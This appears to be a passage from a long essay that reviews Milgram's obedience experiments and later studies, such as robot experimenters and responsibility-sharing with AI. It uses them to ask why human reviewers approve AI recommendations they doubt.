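Many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and groaned, and 14 of the 40 laughed nervously, three of them uncontrollably. One observer saw a confident businessman break down within 20 minutes. At one point the man pressed a fist to his brow and said "Oh God, let's stop it", but he still went on to 450 volts.

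Milgram's participants seem to have acted against their own judgment. In an interview straight afterwards, they rated the last shocks they had given at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale of painfulness, so they had not persuaded themselves that the learner was fine. Many said during the session that shocking a man who objected was wrong or senseless. They had nothing material to lose by stopping, since the money was already theirs and the experimenter had no power to punish them.

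The 65% figure still can't be read as the share of people who went along against their own judgment, because some participants stayed calm throughout and Milgram did not record what each one privately thought he should do at each switch. The figure also depends heavily on the set-up. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) cites historical research suggesting that Milgram refined his procedure until it produced high compliance. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) reports that 43.6% of the 740 participants across 21 versions of the experiment went to the end, so most refused at some point.

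### When the experimenters disagreed

In a later variation, two experimenters in identical coats ran the session together. They agreed until the 150-volt shock, when the learner made his first strong protest. One experimenter then told the teacher to go on, and the other told him to stop. Of the 20 participants, one had already quit, 18 stopped at that point, and one gave one more shock. Some tried to find out which experimenter was in charge.

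The disagreement did not stop every participant permanently. Milgram's archive includes a second part of this variation in which participants could go up to 450 volts, and Haslam and colleagues count 4 of the 20 as having done so. That 20% rate is still very low for these experiments.

Milgram also tried a version in which one of the two experimenters took the learner's place, supposedly because a volunteer had cancelled. At 150 volts he shouted to be let out, while his colleague at the desk told the teacher to continue. Thirteen of 20 participants went to the end, the same proportion as in the baseline, so a scientist in the learner's chair apparently had no more influence than the usual learner, an accountant. Participants stopped when someone running the session told them to, but not merely because a scientist wanted to stop.

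### The agentic state

In his 1974 book on the experiments, Milgram argued that people usually act for their own purposes and check what they do against their conscience. When they enter a hierarchy whose authority they accept, they may shift into what he called the agentic state, where they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. They then feel responsible to the authority for doing the job well, but not for its effects on other people.

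Milgram summarised this with an inequality. A person obeys when

*B* > *s* − *r*,

and disobeys when the right-hand side is larger. *B* stands for the forces that bind the person to the task, such as having promised to help, the awkwardness of defying someone to his face, and all the shocks already given, which would look like a mistake if the person stopped now. The strain of hurting the learner is *s*, and *r* is whatever relieves that strain, such as looking away or complaining while carrying on.

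Milgram's theory has difficulty explaining why participants trembled. A person who felt no responsibility for the shocks should have been able to give them calmly. Milgram answered that the shift into an agentic state was only partial in a laboratory, and that the tension was evidence of this. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a calm participant counts as fully agentic and a distressed one as partly agentic.

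Milgram also asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, defend the agentic state theory but acknowledge that the answers fit it poorly. Participants who had refused to continue held themselves mainly responsible. Those who had obeyed fully blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves, although someone acting purely as another person's instrument should have blamed him almost entirely. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that participants answered after the fact, when self-blame is likely, and may have felt differently while giving the shocks. If so, their answers are not evidence for or against the theory.

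Participants also did things that a mere instrument would not. Many tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answer as they read out the options, according to Uzelac and Yang's textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority*. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (2018), Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues looked for the same behaviour towards a computer-generated learner. They found that people helped him and hesitated over the shocks even while they followed instructions.

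### Engaged followership

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, think participants were much less passive than Milgram believed. (This is Alexander Haslam, not the Nick Haslam who worked on the meta-analysis.) In their account, which they call engaged followership, participants faced incompatible moral demands from the experimenter and the learner, and sided with the one they identified with more. They think those who continued did so because they believed in the science and wanted to help the experimenter, who represented it. One participant wrote to Milgram afterwards that he was "happy to have been of service".

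If this is correct, many of the obedient participants did not fully act against their judgment. They disliked giving the shocks but thought the experiment justified them, much as a nurse may dislike giving a child a painful injection. A reviewer could similarly think that the AI is probably wrong about a patient but that the system does enough good overall to deserve support.

The prods are Haslam and Reicher's best-known evidence. Participants tended to continue when the experimenter said the experiment required it, and typically refused when he told them they had no choice. This fourth prod was the only outright order, so it should have worked best if people were obeying orders. In *Shock Treatment*, a restaging with actors as participants, one woman was told she didn't have a choice. She answered, "I think I do have a choice", and refused to go on.

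However, the fourth prod came last, so the only people who heard it had just resisted three others. They might have refused whatever the experimenter said next. A 2014 experiment by Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this problem by comparing different prods during an unpleasant task, and Uzelac and Yang report that appeals to science were better than orders at keeping people going. Grzyb and Dolinski object that the task was online, hurt nobody and involved no real pressure from an authority.

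They also read the fourth prod differently. A polite request from someone in charge, such as a boss's "could you possibly", can work as a command. They add that telling participants they had no choice broke an earlier promise that they could leave at any time. The point about the promise fits modern versions of the experiment better than the original. Milgram reported in 1963 that participants were assured they could keep the money whatever happened, which is not quite permission to leave.

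In a meta-analysis, Haslam and colleagues coded 21 of Milgram's variations on 14 features, such as whether the experimenter was in the room. They used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed the odds of going to 450 volts with the others held constant. Explicit direction had the largest effect. When the experimenter told participants to raise the shocks, 49% went to 450 volts, compared with 12% in the three variations that let participants choose the level. The regression coefficient for leaving out the direction was −2.79, which multiplies the odds by e^−2.79, or about one-sixteenth.

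This result fits Milgram's theory well, since an agent needs someone to tell them what to do. But it does not refute engaged followership, because a volunteer who cares about the study also relies on instructions to know what it requires. Without an instruction to go up a level, they have no reason to think the study requires 450 volts.

Prestige is a better test, and the evidence on it is less favorable to Haslam and Reicher. They expected people to identify less with a study in a commercial building than with one at Yale, and they pointed out that obedience fell from about 65% at Yale to 47.5% when Milgram moved to a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut. But in the meta-analysis, the setting made no reliable difference after adjusting for the other features. Nor do its results support Uzelac and Yang, who cite it as showing that the perceived legitimacy of the science had the strongest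 effect on obedience. If anything, people obeyed somewhat more when a fellow participant took the experimenter's place, though Haslam and colleagues suspect this was a statistical accident.

More recent experiments support the same conclusion. Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025), in *Doubting the power of prestige*, told some participants they were helping with science and others that they were helping with marketing, and ran sessions both inside and outside a university. Neither the stated purpose nor the location significantly affected obedience. PsyPost describes an online study in which 396 people were slightly more likely to finish a task for neuroscience than for social science, the direction engaged followership predicts.

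Le and Caspar (2026), in *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, had 70 people in Ghent take turns hearing orders to give another participant a real, mildly painful shock. They could see the other person's hand twitch on a live video. Each person heard 64 orders to shock and 32 orders not to, and chose between two buttons every time. Those who identified strongly with the experimenter refused about as often as those who did not, though the study had too few people to rule out a moderate difference. The experimenter gave the orders through headphones from another room, so nobody had to refuse her in person.

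Another of Le and Caspar's results is more favourable to engaged followership. They estimated how much control people felt by asking how long a beep took to follow each button press, since people tend to underestimate the gap when they feel they caused the outcome. Participants who identified weakly with the experimenter showed a stronger sense of control when they refused than when they obeyed. Those who identified strongly showed no difference, as one might expect if obeying felt more like their own choice. So identification may affect how people feel when they obey without much affecting whether they obey.

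### Two people to avoid hurting

Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb, psychologists at SWPS University in Poland, have proposed a third explanation. They treat the experiment as an avoidance–avoidance conflict, in which a person has to choose between two things they would rather avoid. Participants did not want to hurt the learner, but they also did not want to refuse the experimenter and let him down. Grzyb says that in such a conflict no choice is obvious and "none is better than the other" (Medical Xpress, 2024).

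This explains the distress without assuming any special state of mind, since anyone who has to hurt one of two people will be upset. It also fits the two-experimenter variation, where stopping no longer meant defying everyone in charge. When one experimenter took the learner's place in the chair, the participant again had to either hurt one person or disappoint the other, and obedience returned to its usual level. Dolinski and Grzyb tested the idea more directly by varying who was in the room, and found that the experimenter's presence raised obedience while the learner's reduced it.

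Milgram noticed that people feared seeming arrogant and rude if they broke off. Grzyb and Dolinski describe how the philosopher Raphaël Künstler sorted Milgram's variations by whether stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter. On average, 54.61% of participants went to the end when it did and 11.25% when it did not. The effect of having to confront the experimenter probably overlaps a lot with the effect of explicit direction, because nobody has to confront an experimenter who has not told them to do anything. Milgram's variations cannot fully separate the two.

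The conflict explanation has its own weakness. If obedience depends on how much a person minds hurting the learner and how much they mind offending the experimenter, some combination of the two will fit almost any result. The explanation is most useful when an experimenter changes one of these factors and predicts the result in advance. Grzyb and Dolinski defend both this explanation and the agentic state, and don't see them as rivals. The pairing is slightly odd, because someone who agonises over which of two people to hurt still seems to feel responsible for the choice.

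Avoidance of conflict is probably the best-supported explanation for why people who doubted still continued. It predicts visible discomfort, allows that they still cared about the learner, and explains why small changes in the situation had large effects. Engaged followership may describe the calmer participants better. There is no strong reason to expect one explanation to cover everyone, and Grzyb and Dolinski note that Milgram's participants gave a wide variety of reasons in their interviews.

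### Did participants believe the shocks were real?

None of this matters much if participants knew that nobody was getting hurt, because anyone who suspected a trick and pressed the switch would have been playing along. The experimenter seemed unbothered by the pounding, and some participants may have reasoned that a respectable university like Yale would not let them kill a man. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have been sceptical, and that Milgram's own notes suggest some variations were hard to take seriously.

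Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris went back to Milgram's data to check whether participants obeyed because they thought the shocks were fake. They report in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. The second result is more important because, if disbelief explained obedience, the people who went to 450 volts should have been much more sceptical than those who refused. Obedient participants mostly did not claim to have known the shocks were fake, even though this would have given them an excuse for what they did.

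Niemi and colleagues also ask why people would have been so upset if they had known the shocks were fake, but distress does not prove that they believed the shocks were real. Participants in virtual-reality versions of the experiment also show considerable stress. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006), for example, people gave shocks to a virtual character who obviously could not feel them. The distress does suggest that people found the situation hard to treat as a game.

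Le and Caspar avoided the problem of disbelief by using real shocks and no deception. People still obeyed many of the orders, although 49 of the 70 disobeyed more than five times. Disbelief therefore cannot fully explain obedience, at least when the pain is mild and the other person has agreed to it. It is harder to say whether disbelief inflated Milgram's 65% obedience rate.

Tape recordings show that the experimenter also departed from his script, often going beyond the four prods. Haslam and colleagues think this probably affected how many shocks people gave. The Open University's *‘Please continue’*, which draws on tapes of 140 sessions, describes one current theory that he effectively coerced participants. The more he argued and insisted, the less their behaviour resembles a reviewer's response to a recommendation on a screen.

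### Orders from a robot

If people obey because they don't want to offend a person, they should obey a machine much less. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński tested this in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (2023) by having a robot act as the experimenter. For ethical reasons, they used a shortened version of Milgram's procedure that ends at the tenth switch, or 150 volts. Twenty people took instructions from the robot and 20 from a professor.

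In each group, 18 of 20 people pressed all ten switches. Two people refused the professor, one at the seventh switch and one at the ninth, and two refused the robot, both at the eighth, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*. Konrad Maj, who supervised the experiment, said that to their knowledge it was the first to show that people would hurt someone because a robot told them to.

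The matching 90% rates are only weak evidence that people obey a robot as readily as a person. With only 20 people in each group, the true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points in either direction. Almost everyone also obeys in the short procedure, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. In *Authority Knows No Gender*, a laboratory study of 80 people, 88% obeyed a female experimenter and 90% a male one. The robot result does show that people will follow a machine's harmful instructions in a university laboratory.

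A later study by Maj, Grzyb, Doliński and Franjo (2025) used a task closer to office work. Participants did the very boring job of changing computer file extensions while either a person or a humanoid robot called Pepper supervised them. If they paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor encouraged them to continue. SWPS University reports that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. People supervised by the robot also worked more slowly, averaging 82 seconds per file and 224 files in total, compared with 23 seconds and 355 files for those supervised by the human.

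Researchers at the University of Manitoba, who had devised this task, found a wider gap in 2013. Forty-six per cent of their participants kept going for a small humanoid robot and 86% for a person. In a follow-up, about the same share as for the robot, 50%, kept going for a machine that looked like a computer server. The server is the closest thing in these experiments to the software on a claims assessor's screen.

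Studies that use boring tasks measure persistence more than conscience, however, because participants who keep renaming files are not harming anyone or approving anything they think is wrong. These studies also cannot show whether participants were obeying the robot or the people who had put it there. A participant who finds the robot ridiculous may still not want to ruin a professor's experiment. This reluctance resembles the indirect social pressure that Deutsch and Gerard allowed for.

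### From the shock generator to the claims desk

*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023) divides obedience into four elements: a legitimate authority, a demand that the person sees as immoral, an experience of conflict, and a resolution of that conflict in the authority's favour. When the claims assessor signs a refusal they doubt, the fourth element is clearly present and the third often is, but it is less clear whether the first two are.

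An AI system usually makes recommendations rather than giving orders, and it has no right to tell the reviewer what to do. In this respect, it resembles the variations of Milgram's experiment in which participants chose the shock level themselves and only 12% went up to the maximum. If the AI's recommendation were the only influence on reviewers, research on obedience would suggest that most of those who thought it was wrong would reject it.

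The employer can add the missing order. NaviHealth did so with its length-of-stay target, and Beebe's hospital did so with its rule about alerts. In both cases, a manager with a recognised right to give instructions had, in effect, told staff to do what the software said. The employer is then the authority in Milgram's sense, and the software is closer to the word list and switches in his experiment. Obedience could therefore vary widely between workplaces that use the same software.

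The doubt is also of a different kind. Milgram's participants mostly had a moral objection. They believed that the learner was in pain and wanted to stop, and "please continue" gave them no evidence otherwise. A reviewer usually doubts a factual judgment, such as whether a patient can manage at home or whether a blood count means an infection. An AI's answer can be evidence on such a question, so a reviewer may sensibly become less sure of their own view after seeing it. The nearest equivalent in Milgram's experiment was the experimenter's assurance that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage, which participants had no way to check.

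In Milgram's inequality, the strain of approving an AI's recommendation is something like *p* × *h*, where *p* is the probability the reviewer assigns to the AI being wrong and *h* is the harm that approving a wrong answer would do. For Milgram's participants, *p* was close to 1. A reviewer who is 60% sure the AI is wrong, in a case where a mistake would be unpleasant but reversible, feels much less strain than a man listening to someone pound on a wall, so far less pressure is needed to outweigh it. The experiments may therefore underestimate how easily reviewers go along with outputs they think are probably wrong, even if they overestimate how upset those reviewers would be.

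When the reviewer is nearly certain that the recommendation is wrong and the harm is serious, the factual doubt becomes a moral one. An assessor who is sure that a patient will fall and break a hip at home is being asked to hurt someone, which is much closer to what Milgram asked of his subjects.

Reviewers also work under different pressures from Milgram's participants. The participants risked no punishment for refusing, whereas NaviHealth's former case managers said their jobs were at risk. When someone complies to keep their job, that motive explains their compliance without a theory of obedience. But Milgram's participants had only minutes to think and nobody to consult, and each shock was only slightly worse than the last. Reviewers usually handle separate cases and can often ask a colleague. They may still get trapped in a similar way, since an assessor who has approved 40 doubtful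 refusals can't reject the next one without wondering whether the earlier approvals were wrong.

Milgram noticed another difference that may help distinguish obedience from other kinds of influence. People who go along with their peers tend to play down the influence afterwards and present their answers as their own, while people who obey an authority point to the order. The analysts in Anthropic's trial behaved like people going along with peers, since few of them mentioned the AI agent afterwards, whereas Beebe pointed to the hospital's rules, as people who obey an authority do. A reviewer who says "the policy required it" is probably closer to Milgram's participants than one who repeats the AI's reasons.

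The three explanations make different predictions about reviewers who still doubt an output after seeing the AI's reasons:

| Explanation | Why the reviewer approves | What should make it more common | What the reviewer would say in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic state | The decision seems to belong to the employer | Clear instructions from a recognised superior | "It was probably wrong, but it wasn't my decision" |
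| Engaged followership | The reviewer believes in what the employer is trying to do | Commitment to that purpose, and appeals to it in place of blunt orders | "It was probably wrong, but supporting the system was right" |
| Avoidance–avoidance conflict | Refusing would upset or disappoint someone | Having to confront a manager in order to override | "It was wrong, and I wish I had refused" |

Telling reviewers "you must follow the AI" would distinguish the first two explanations, because approval should rise if they are acting as agents and fall if they are engaged followers. The conflict explanation leads to a more practical prediction, that assessors should reject more of the outputs they doubt, without becoming more doubtful, if they can do so by ticking a box instead of ringing the manager who bought the software.

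The evidence on AI fits the conflict explanation best so far, though not by much. Liel and Zalmanson found that discomfort about disagreeing with an AI partly explained why people followed its wrong answers. Allegheny County's screeners complicate this explanation, because they often departed from the risk score even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Asking for approval may not have felt like a confrontation if supervisors usually agreed. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to different ways of overriding the same AI and record their private judgments just before they decide.

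## Does an AI's involvement make reviewers feel less responsible?

An assessor who signs a refusal they doubt to avoid an argument with a manager may still feel fully responsible for it. But software might also make signing easier by making the refusal feel like somebody else's decision. Experiments suggest that how responsible people feel depends on how much choice they think they have, and that they sometimes take more of the blame when working with an AI than with another person. The evidence on whether feeling less responsible leads people to approve outputs they doubt is weaker than it first appears.

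### Where responsibility might go

Responsibility shifting means feeling or claiming less responsibility for an outcome because another person or a machine took part in it. Psychologists have described several ways this could happen. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students alone in separate rooms talked over an intercom and heard another student apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané argued that the responsibility to act had spread across everyone who could hear, and called this diffusion of responsibility.

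Diffusion of responsibility can occur whenever other people might also act, even if none of them is an authority. At NaviHealth, a case manager might have let a doubtful denial through because a physician would check it, and the physician might have signed it because the case manager had already read the file. The algorithm adds another check, but people may rely more on each other than on the software. If diffusion is at work, reviewers should approve doubtful outputs more often as the number of other checkers grows.

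Albert Bandura, a psychologist who studied how people excuse their own harmful conduct, used the term "displacement of responsibility" for a different process, in which people see their act as the doing of the authority that called for it, much as in Milgram's agentic state. An assessor who says "the policy decided" is displacing responsibility. Telling the assessor that the policy is only advisory should affect this, but hiring three more assessors shouldn't.

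Diffusion and displacement both concern what people believe about responsibility, and anyone who has done harm has an obvious reason to deny responsibility for it. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (Caspar, Christensen and colleagues, 2016), the psychologist Emilie Caspar and her colleagues tried to get around this with the indirect measure that Le and Caspar later used in Ghent. A shorter perceived delay between a key press and a tone indicates a stronger feeling of control. Participants harmed another participant, by costing them money or causing them pain, sometimes by choice and sometimes on orders. The delay seemed longer when they acted on orders, which suggests that orders weaken the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an outcome.

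A later experiment complicates the idea that responsibility passes up to whoever gives the order. In *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), participants took turns as a commander, an agent who gave painful shocks, and a victim. Agents had a weaker sense of agency under orders, but so did commanders when they made someone else act. A manager who sets a rule and an assessor who follows it may likewise both feel that they didn't quite make the decision. This is only an analogy, since an AI's recommendation is much milder than an order to hurt someone, and time estimates of a fraction of a second are very different from an assessor's feelings about a patient.

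An assessor with a weakened sense of agency might accept full responsibility if asked, yet experience clicking "approve" as a routine movement rather than as something they are doing to a patient. Most experiments on AI rely on questionnaires, which would miss this.

### A drone with fewer options

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI narrows an overseer's choices. They had 274 people watch ten short videos from a delivery drone. In each video something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six, while for the other groups a simulated AI had greyed out two, four or five as unsafe. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the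 drone" on a seven-point scale.

People who could select only one action felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another, so the AI could remove four of the six options without clearly changing how responsible people felt. But each group had only about 70 people, so the study could easily have missed a small decline.

Participants with only one option may have been right to feel less responsible. They couldn't have overlooked a better action, and they agreed less that they had caused the crash or could have prevented it. They could still reject the action, but this would not have saved the drone, and they did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. A claims assessor who can approve or reject a refusal has more choice, because rejecting it keeps the patient in care. An assessor whose manager reverses every rejection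 is much closer to the single-option group.

Overseers with one option felt less responsible, but they did not clearly hold anyone else more responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. According to the paper's summary, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not either, although the results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. This pattern does not fit diffusion or displacement especially well, but it does fit the simpler idea that people feel responsible for things they could have changed.

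### Sharing the blame for bad loans

Across four online experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had 1,801 people read about a bank's lending team made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. Some participants imagined being on the team, and others read about someone else. In the story, the bank had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing suggested that one member was more at fault. Participants then divided responsibility between the two members using sliders from 0 to 100.

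In every experiment, participants gave the human a larger share of the responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was a colleague. In the fourth, people who imagined themselves on the team took 56% of the responsibility with an AI partner and 45% with a colleague. When they judged a stranger called Jo, they gave Jo 64% with an AI partner and 55% with a colleague, so they held themselves less responsible than Jo in both cases.

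Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In their second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point effect. In the fourth experiment, beliefs about whether the AI could plan, remember or tell right from wrong did not explain the effect.

However, a slider that divides 100 points can't show how responsible anyone feels overall. Suppose a person feels 5 out of 10 responsible whoever the partner is, and would give a colleague 6 out of 10 and an AI 4 out of 10. The person's share is 5/11, or 45%, with the colleague and 5/9, or 56%, with the AI. These are the same shares as in the fourth experiment, yet the person feels equally responsible in both teams. So the results show that participants gave an AI a smaller share of the blame than a colleague, but not that working with an AI makes people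 feel more responsible. Participants were also imagining a job they didn't have, and the researchers had not registered their analyses in advance.

### Handing over a donation

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found, in two experiments with 5,639 people, that those who want to avoid responsibility are more likely to hand a decision to an AI than to a person, even though people put so little of the blame on an AI. Participants chose between a donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child and one that would give vitamin A supplements to seven children. In the first experiment, the researchers carried out one decision in ten with real money. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to another participant and some could hand it to an AI. If they did, they would never learn which charity got the money.

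In the first experiment, which mostly involved students in Karlsruhe, 17% of those offered an AI handed over the decision, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In the second, which used samples representative of Germany and the United States, the corresponding figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

The students' explanations suggest that most of the extra delegation to the AI came from trust in its judgment rather than a wish to escape responsibility. Of those who delegated to a person, 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 19% of those who delegated to an AI. But because more students delegated to the AI, these percentages represent almost the same number of people, 12 and 13 in groups of 400. The number who said the delegate would make a better decision rose from 1 with a person to 30 with the AI, which accounts for most of the 41 additional students who delegated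 to the AI. However, people may prefer to say they trusted the AI's judgment than to admit they were avoiding a difficult choice.

The second experiment provides better evidence that people wanted to avoid responsibility. Half of its participants knew that their decision was hypothetical, so they had little responsibility to avoid. Making the decision real raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% and lowered delegation to a person from 20.7% to 15.9%. We would expect this if people are more comfortable leaving a moral burden to an AI than to a person. But they might just worry more about a stranger choosing carelessly when real money is involved.

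People who could delegate to the AI also rated its ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the decision was real (2.81 out of 5) than when it was not (2.63). People who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.47 either way. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-justification, in which people come to believe in the AI because that gives them a reason to hand over the decision.

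If this is right, persuasion and responsibility shifting can be hard to tell apart even with good records of private judgments. A reviewer who wants to avoid responsibility may sincerely come to think the AI is right. That reviewer's second private judgment would look like persuasion, although the wish to avoid responsibility came first. The difference in ratings was small, though, so this probably explains only a minority of changed minds.

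Self-interest may strengthen the motive. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people decided how much money to give someone else and could involve an AI. Those who involved it gave less. People who generally cared more about others were more likely to involve it, perhaps because they would otherwise have felt worse about keeping the money. An assessor with a target to meet also gains from a refusal, and might find the refusal easier to accept if software recommends it.

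### Why these results don't conflict

The three sets of experiments asked people about different things at different times:

| Experiments | What varied | When people answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | How many actions the AI left available | After a crash | People felt less responsible only with one option |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Whether the partner was an AI or a person | After learning of a harmful mistake | The human got a larger share of responsibility with an AI |
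| Hüholt and Szech | Whether people could delegate to an AI or a person | Before any outcome | More people delegated to the AI |

Choosing who should make a decision is separate from dividing up the blame for it. A driver may gladly let a navigation app pick the route and still blame themselves for arriving late, because they could have checked the traffic. Similarly, an assessor might prefer to rely on software in a difficult case, then feel that the software can't really share the blame when the patient falls.

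Perceived choice could also explain much of the pattern. People with only one available action had almost no choice and felt less responsible. In one of the lending experiments, people who read about the team thought its human member had more freedom than the AI and gave that person a larger share of the responsibility. In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, people who delegated their choice rated their responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale than people who kept it. The gap was 0.24 points wider when they delegated to an AI. But people chose whether to delegate, so some of those who did may have felt less responsible from the start.

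Other findings are less consistent. Hüholt and Szech's review cites an experiment by Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) that found no significant difference in felt responsibility between all-human teams and teams that included a machine. It also cites a study by Dong and Bocian (2024) in which people assigned more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for someone else's. So an AI's involvement doesn't reduce felt responsibility in general, and reviewers who know that their rejections take effect probably still feel responsible for most of what they approve.

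None of these experiments asked how responsible people feel after approving something they believed was wrong. The drone overseers presumably chose what they thought was the safest action, and the people on the lending team had no reason to think they had done anything wrong. Faas and colleagues point out that moral responsibility usually requires both contributing to an outcome and understanding the situation well enough. An assessor who signs a refusal while expecting the patient to fall meets both conditions, and so has more reason to feel responsible than one persuaded by the software. Nobody seems to have tested whether assessors who sign despite their doubts do feel more responsible.

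### Does feeling less responsible cause deference?

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) might seem to show that reviewers feel less responsible when an AI is involved. In the study, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise, a checklist of which of its five parts were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four parts right and deserved 8, and in the lenient version, the student had one part right and deserved 2. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and the others read that an AI had. They then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

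When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had proposed it gave marks an average of 1.39 points from the fair one, compared with 1.59 points for teachers who thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or about 22% of the colleague group's average. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the source made no significant difference. Teachers who thought the harsh mark came from an AI still corrected about half of the three-point error on average, so most of them did not simply accept it.

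Afterwards, teachers rated whoever had proposed the mark on ability, responsibility and three other qualities. Goulas and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the AI label's effect each rating explained. Perceived ability accounted for 73% of the effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the researchers estimated each share separately and the ratings overlap.

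The responsibility result is weaker evidence of responsibility shifting than it seems, because teachers rated the grader's responsibility, not their own. A teacher who thinks a grader takes marking seriously has a good reason to trust the mark, which is ordinary informational influence. All five ratings were also closely related, so the "responsibility" rating may partly reflect the teacher's overall opinion of the grader.

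The ability result is also puzzling. Goulas and colleagues attribute it to the AI label making teachers think the grader was more able, but they also report that teachers rated the colleague as more able than the AI in both the harsh and lenient versions. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, gave the same account in an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026). In the earlier formula, *ab* is the part of the effect that runs through ability. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, *a* is negative, so *ab* can be positive only if *b* is also negative. Teachers who thought the grader was less able would then have corrected its harsh mark less, which is the reverse of the paper's explanation.

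The study also cannot distinguish teachers who were persuaded from those who still doubted the mark. Teachers were asked for the mark the work deserved, which is close to a private judgment, and made no separate official decision. A teacher who entered 6 may have thought 6 was fair.

### What mediation can't show

Mediation analysis has a more general problem when researchers randomise only the first step. Goulas and colleagues randomly assigned the label, so the label can explain the difference in marks. But they did not randomly assign teachers' opinions of the grader, which teachers gave only after entering a mark, so they describe the mediation results as suggestive.

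Such results can be misleading. Suppose 100 reviewers get wrong advice from an AI and 40 of them follow it, while another 100 get the same advice from a colleague and 20 follow it. Suppose also that how responsible they feel doesn't affect their decisions. Afterwards, everyone rates their own responsibility out of 10. The reviewers who followed the advice give themselves a 3, perhaps as an excuse, and the others give themselves a 6.

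The average rating is then 4.8 in the AI group and 5.4 in the colleague group, so the AI appears to reduce responsibility by 0.6 points. Within each group, everyone at 3 followed the advice and nobody at 6 did, so each extra point of responsibility goes with a drop of one-third in the probability of following it. The part of the effect that seems to run through responsibility is

*ab* = (−0.6) × (−1/3) = 0.20,

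which is the entire difference between 40% and 20%. The analysis would attribute 100% of the effect to responsibility, even though responsibility caused none of it.

Something like this could easily have happened in an experiment on AI explanations by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and let them revise their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. The researchers set the AI to be right only half the time. About half the participants also saw an explanation of each recommendation. On average, people switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one on about one of the 12 cars.

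In Matschak and colleagues' model, people who attributed more responsibility to the AI made this kind of mistake more often (coefficient 0.327). The researchers suggest that people check less carefully when they feel the AI is responsible. But they measured responsibility after the task, partly by asking whether the outcome was "largely due to the AI's estimation". Someone who had repeatedly replaced their own answers with the AI's would agree because it accurately described what they had done.

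The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations, and this had little visible effect on either responsibility or mistakes. Seeing explanations had a correlation of 0.10 with giving responsibility to the AI and about 0.11 with dropping correct answers. Neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.14 with 200 people. Most of the evidence for the proposed chain therefore comes from associations between people's survey answers and their behaviour, and either could have influenced the other.

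The experiments on coercion show that orders can weaken people's sense of agency, but not that a weaker sense of agency makes people obey. A study of self-driving cars gives some reason to doubt that the sense of agency has much effect on whether people intervene. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* reports that people generally accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency. Trust in the system seemed to matter more, since people who trusted it more were less likely to stay aware of their surroundings. However, intentions reported in a survey are weak evidence of how people would behave in an emergency.

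A better test would change responsibility directly. Researchers could have reviewers privately record whether they think an AI's answer is wrong, then tell a random half that someone else will take responsibility for the final decision. If that half approved more of the answers they doubted, and their private judgments stayed the same, they probably did so because they felt less responsible. If their private judgments moved towards the AI's answer, the explanation would be closer to the self-justification that Hüholt and Szech describe.

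### Before and after the harm

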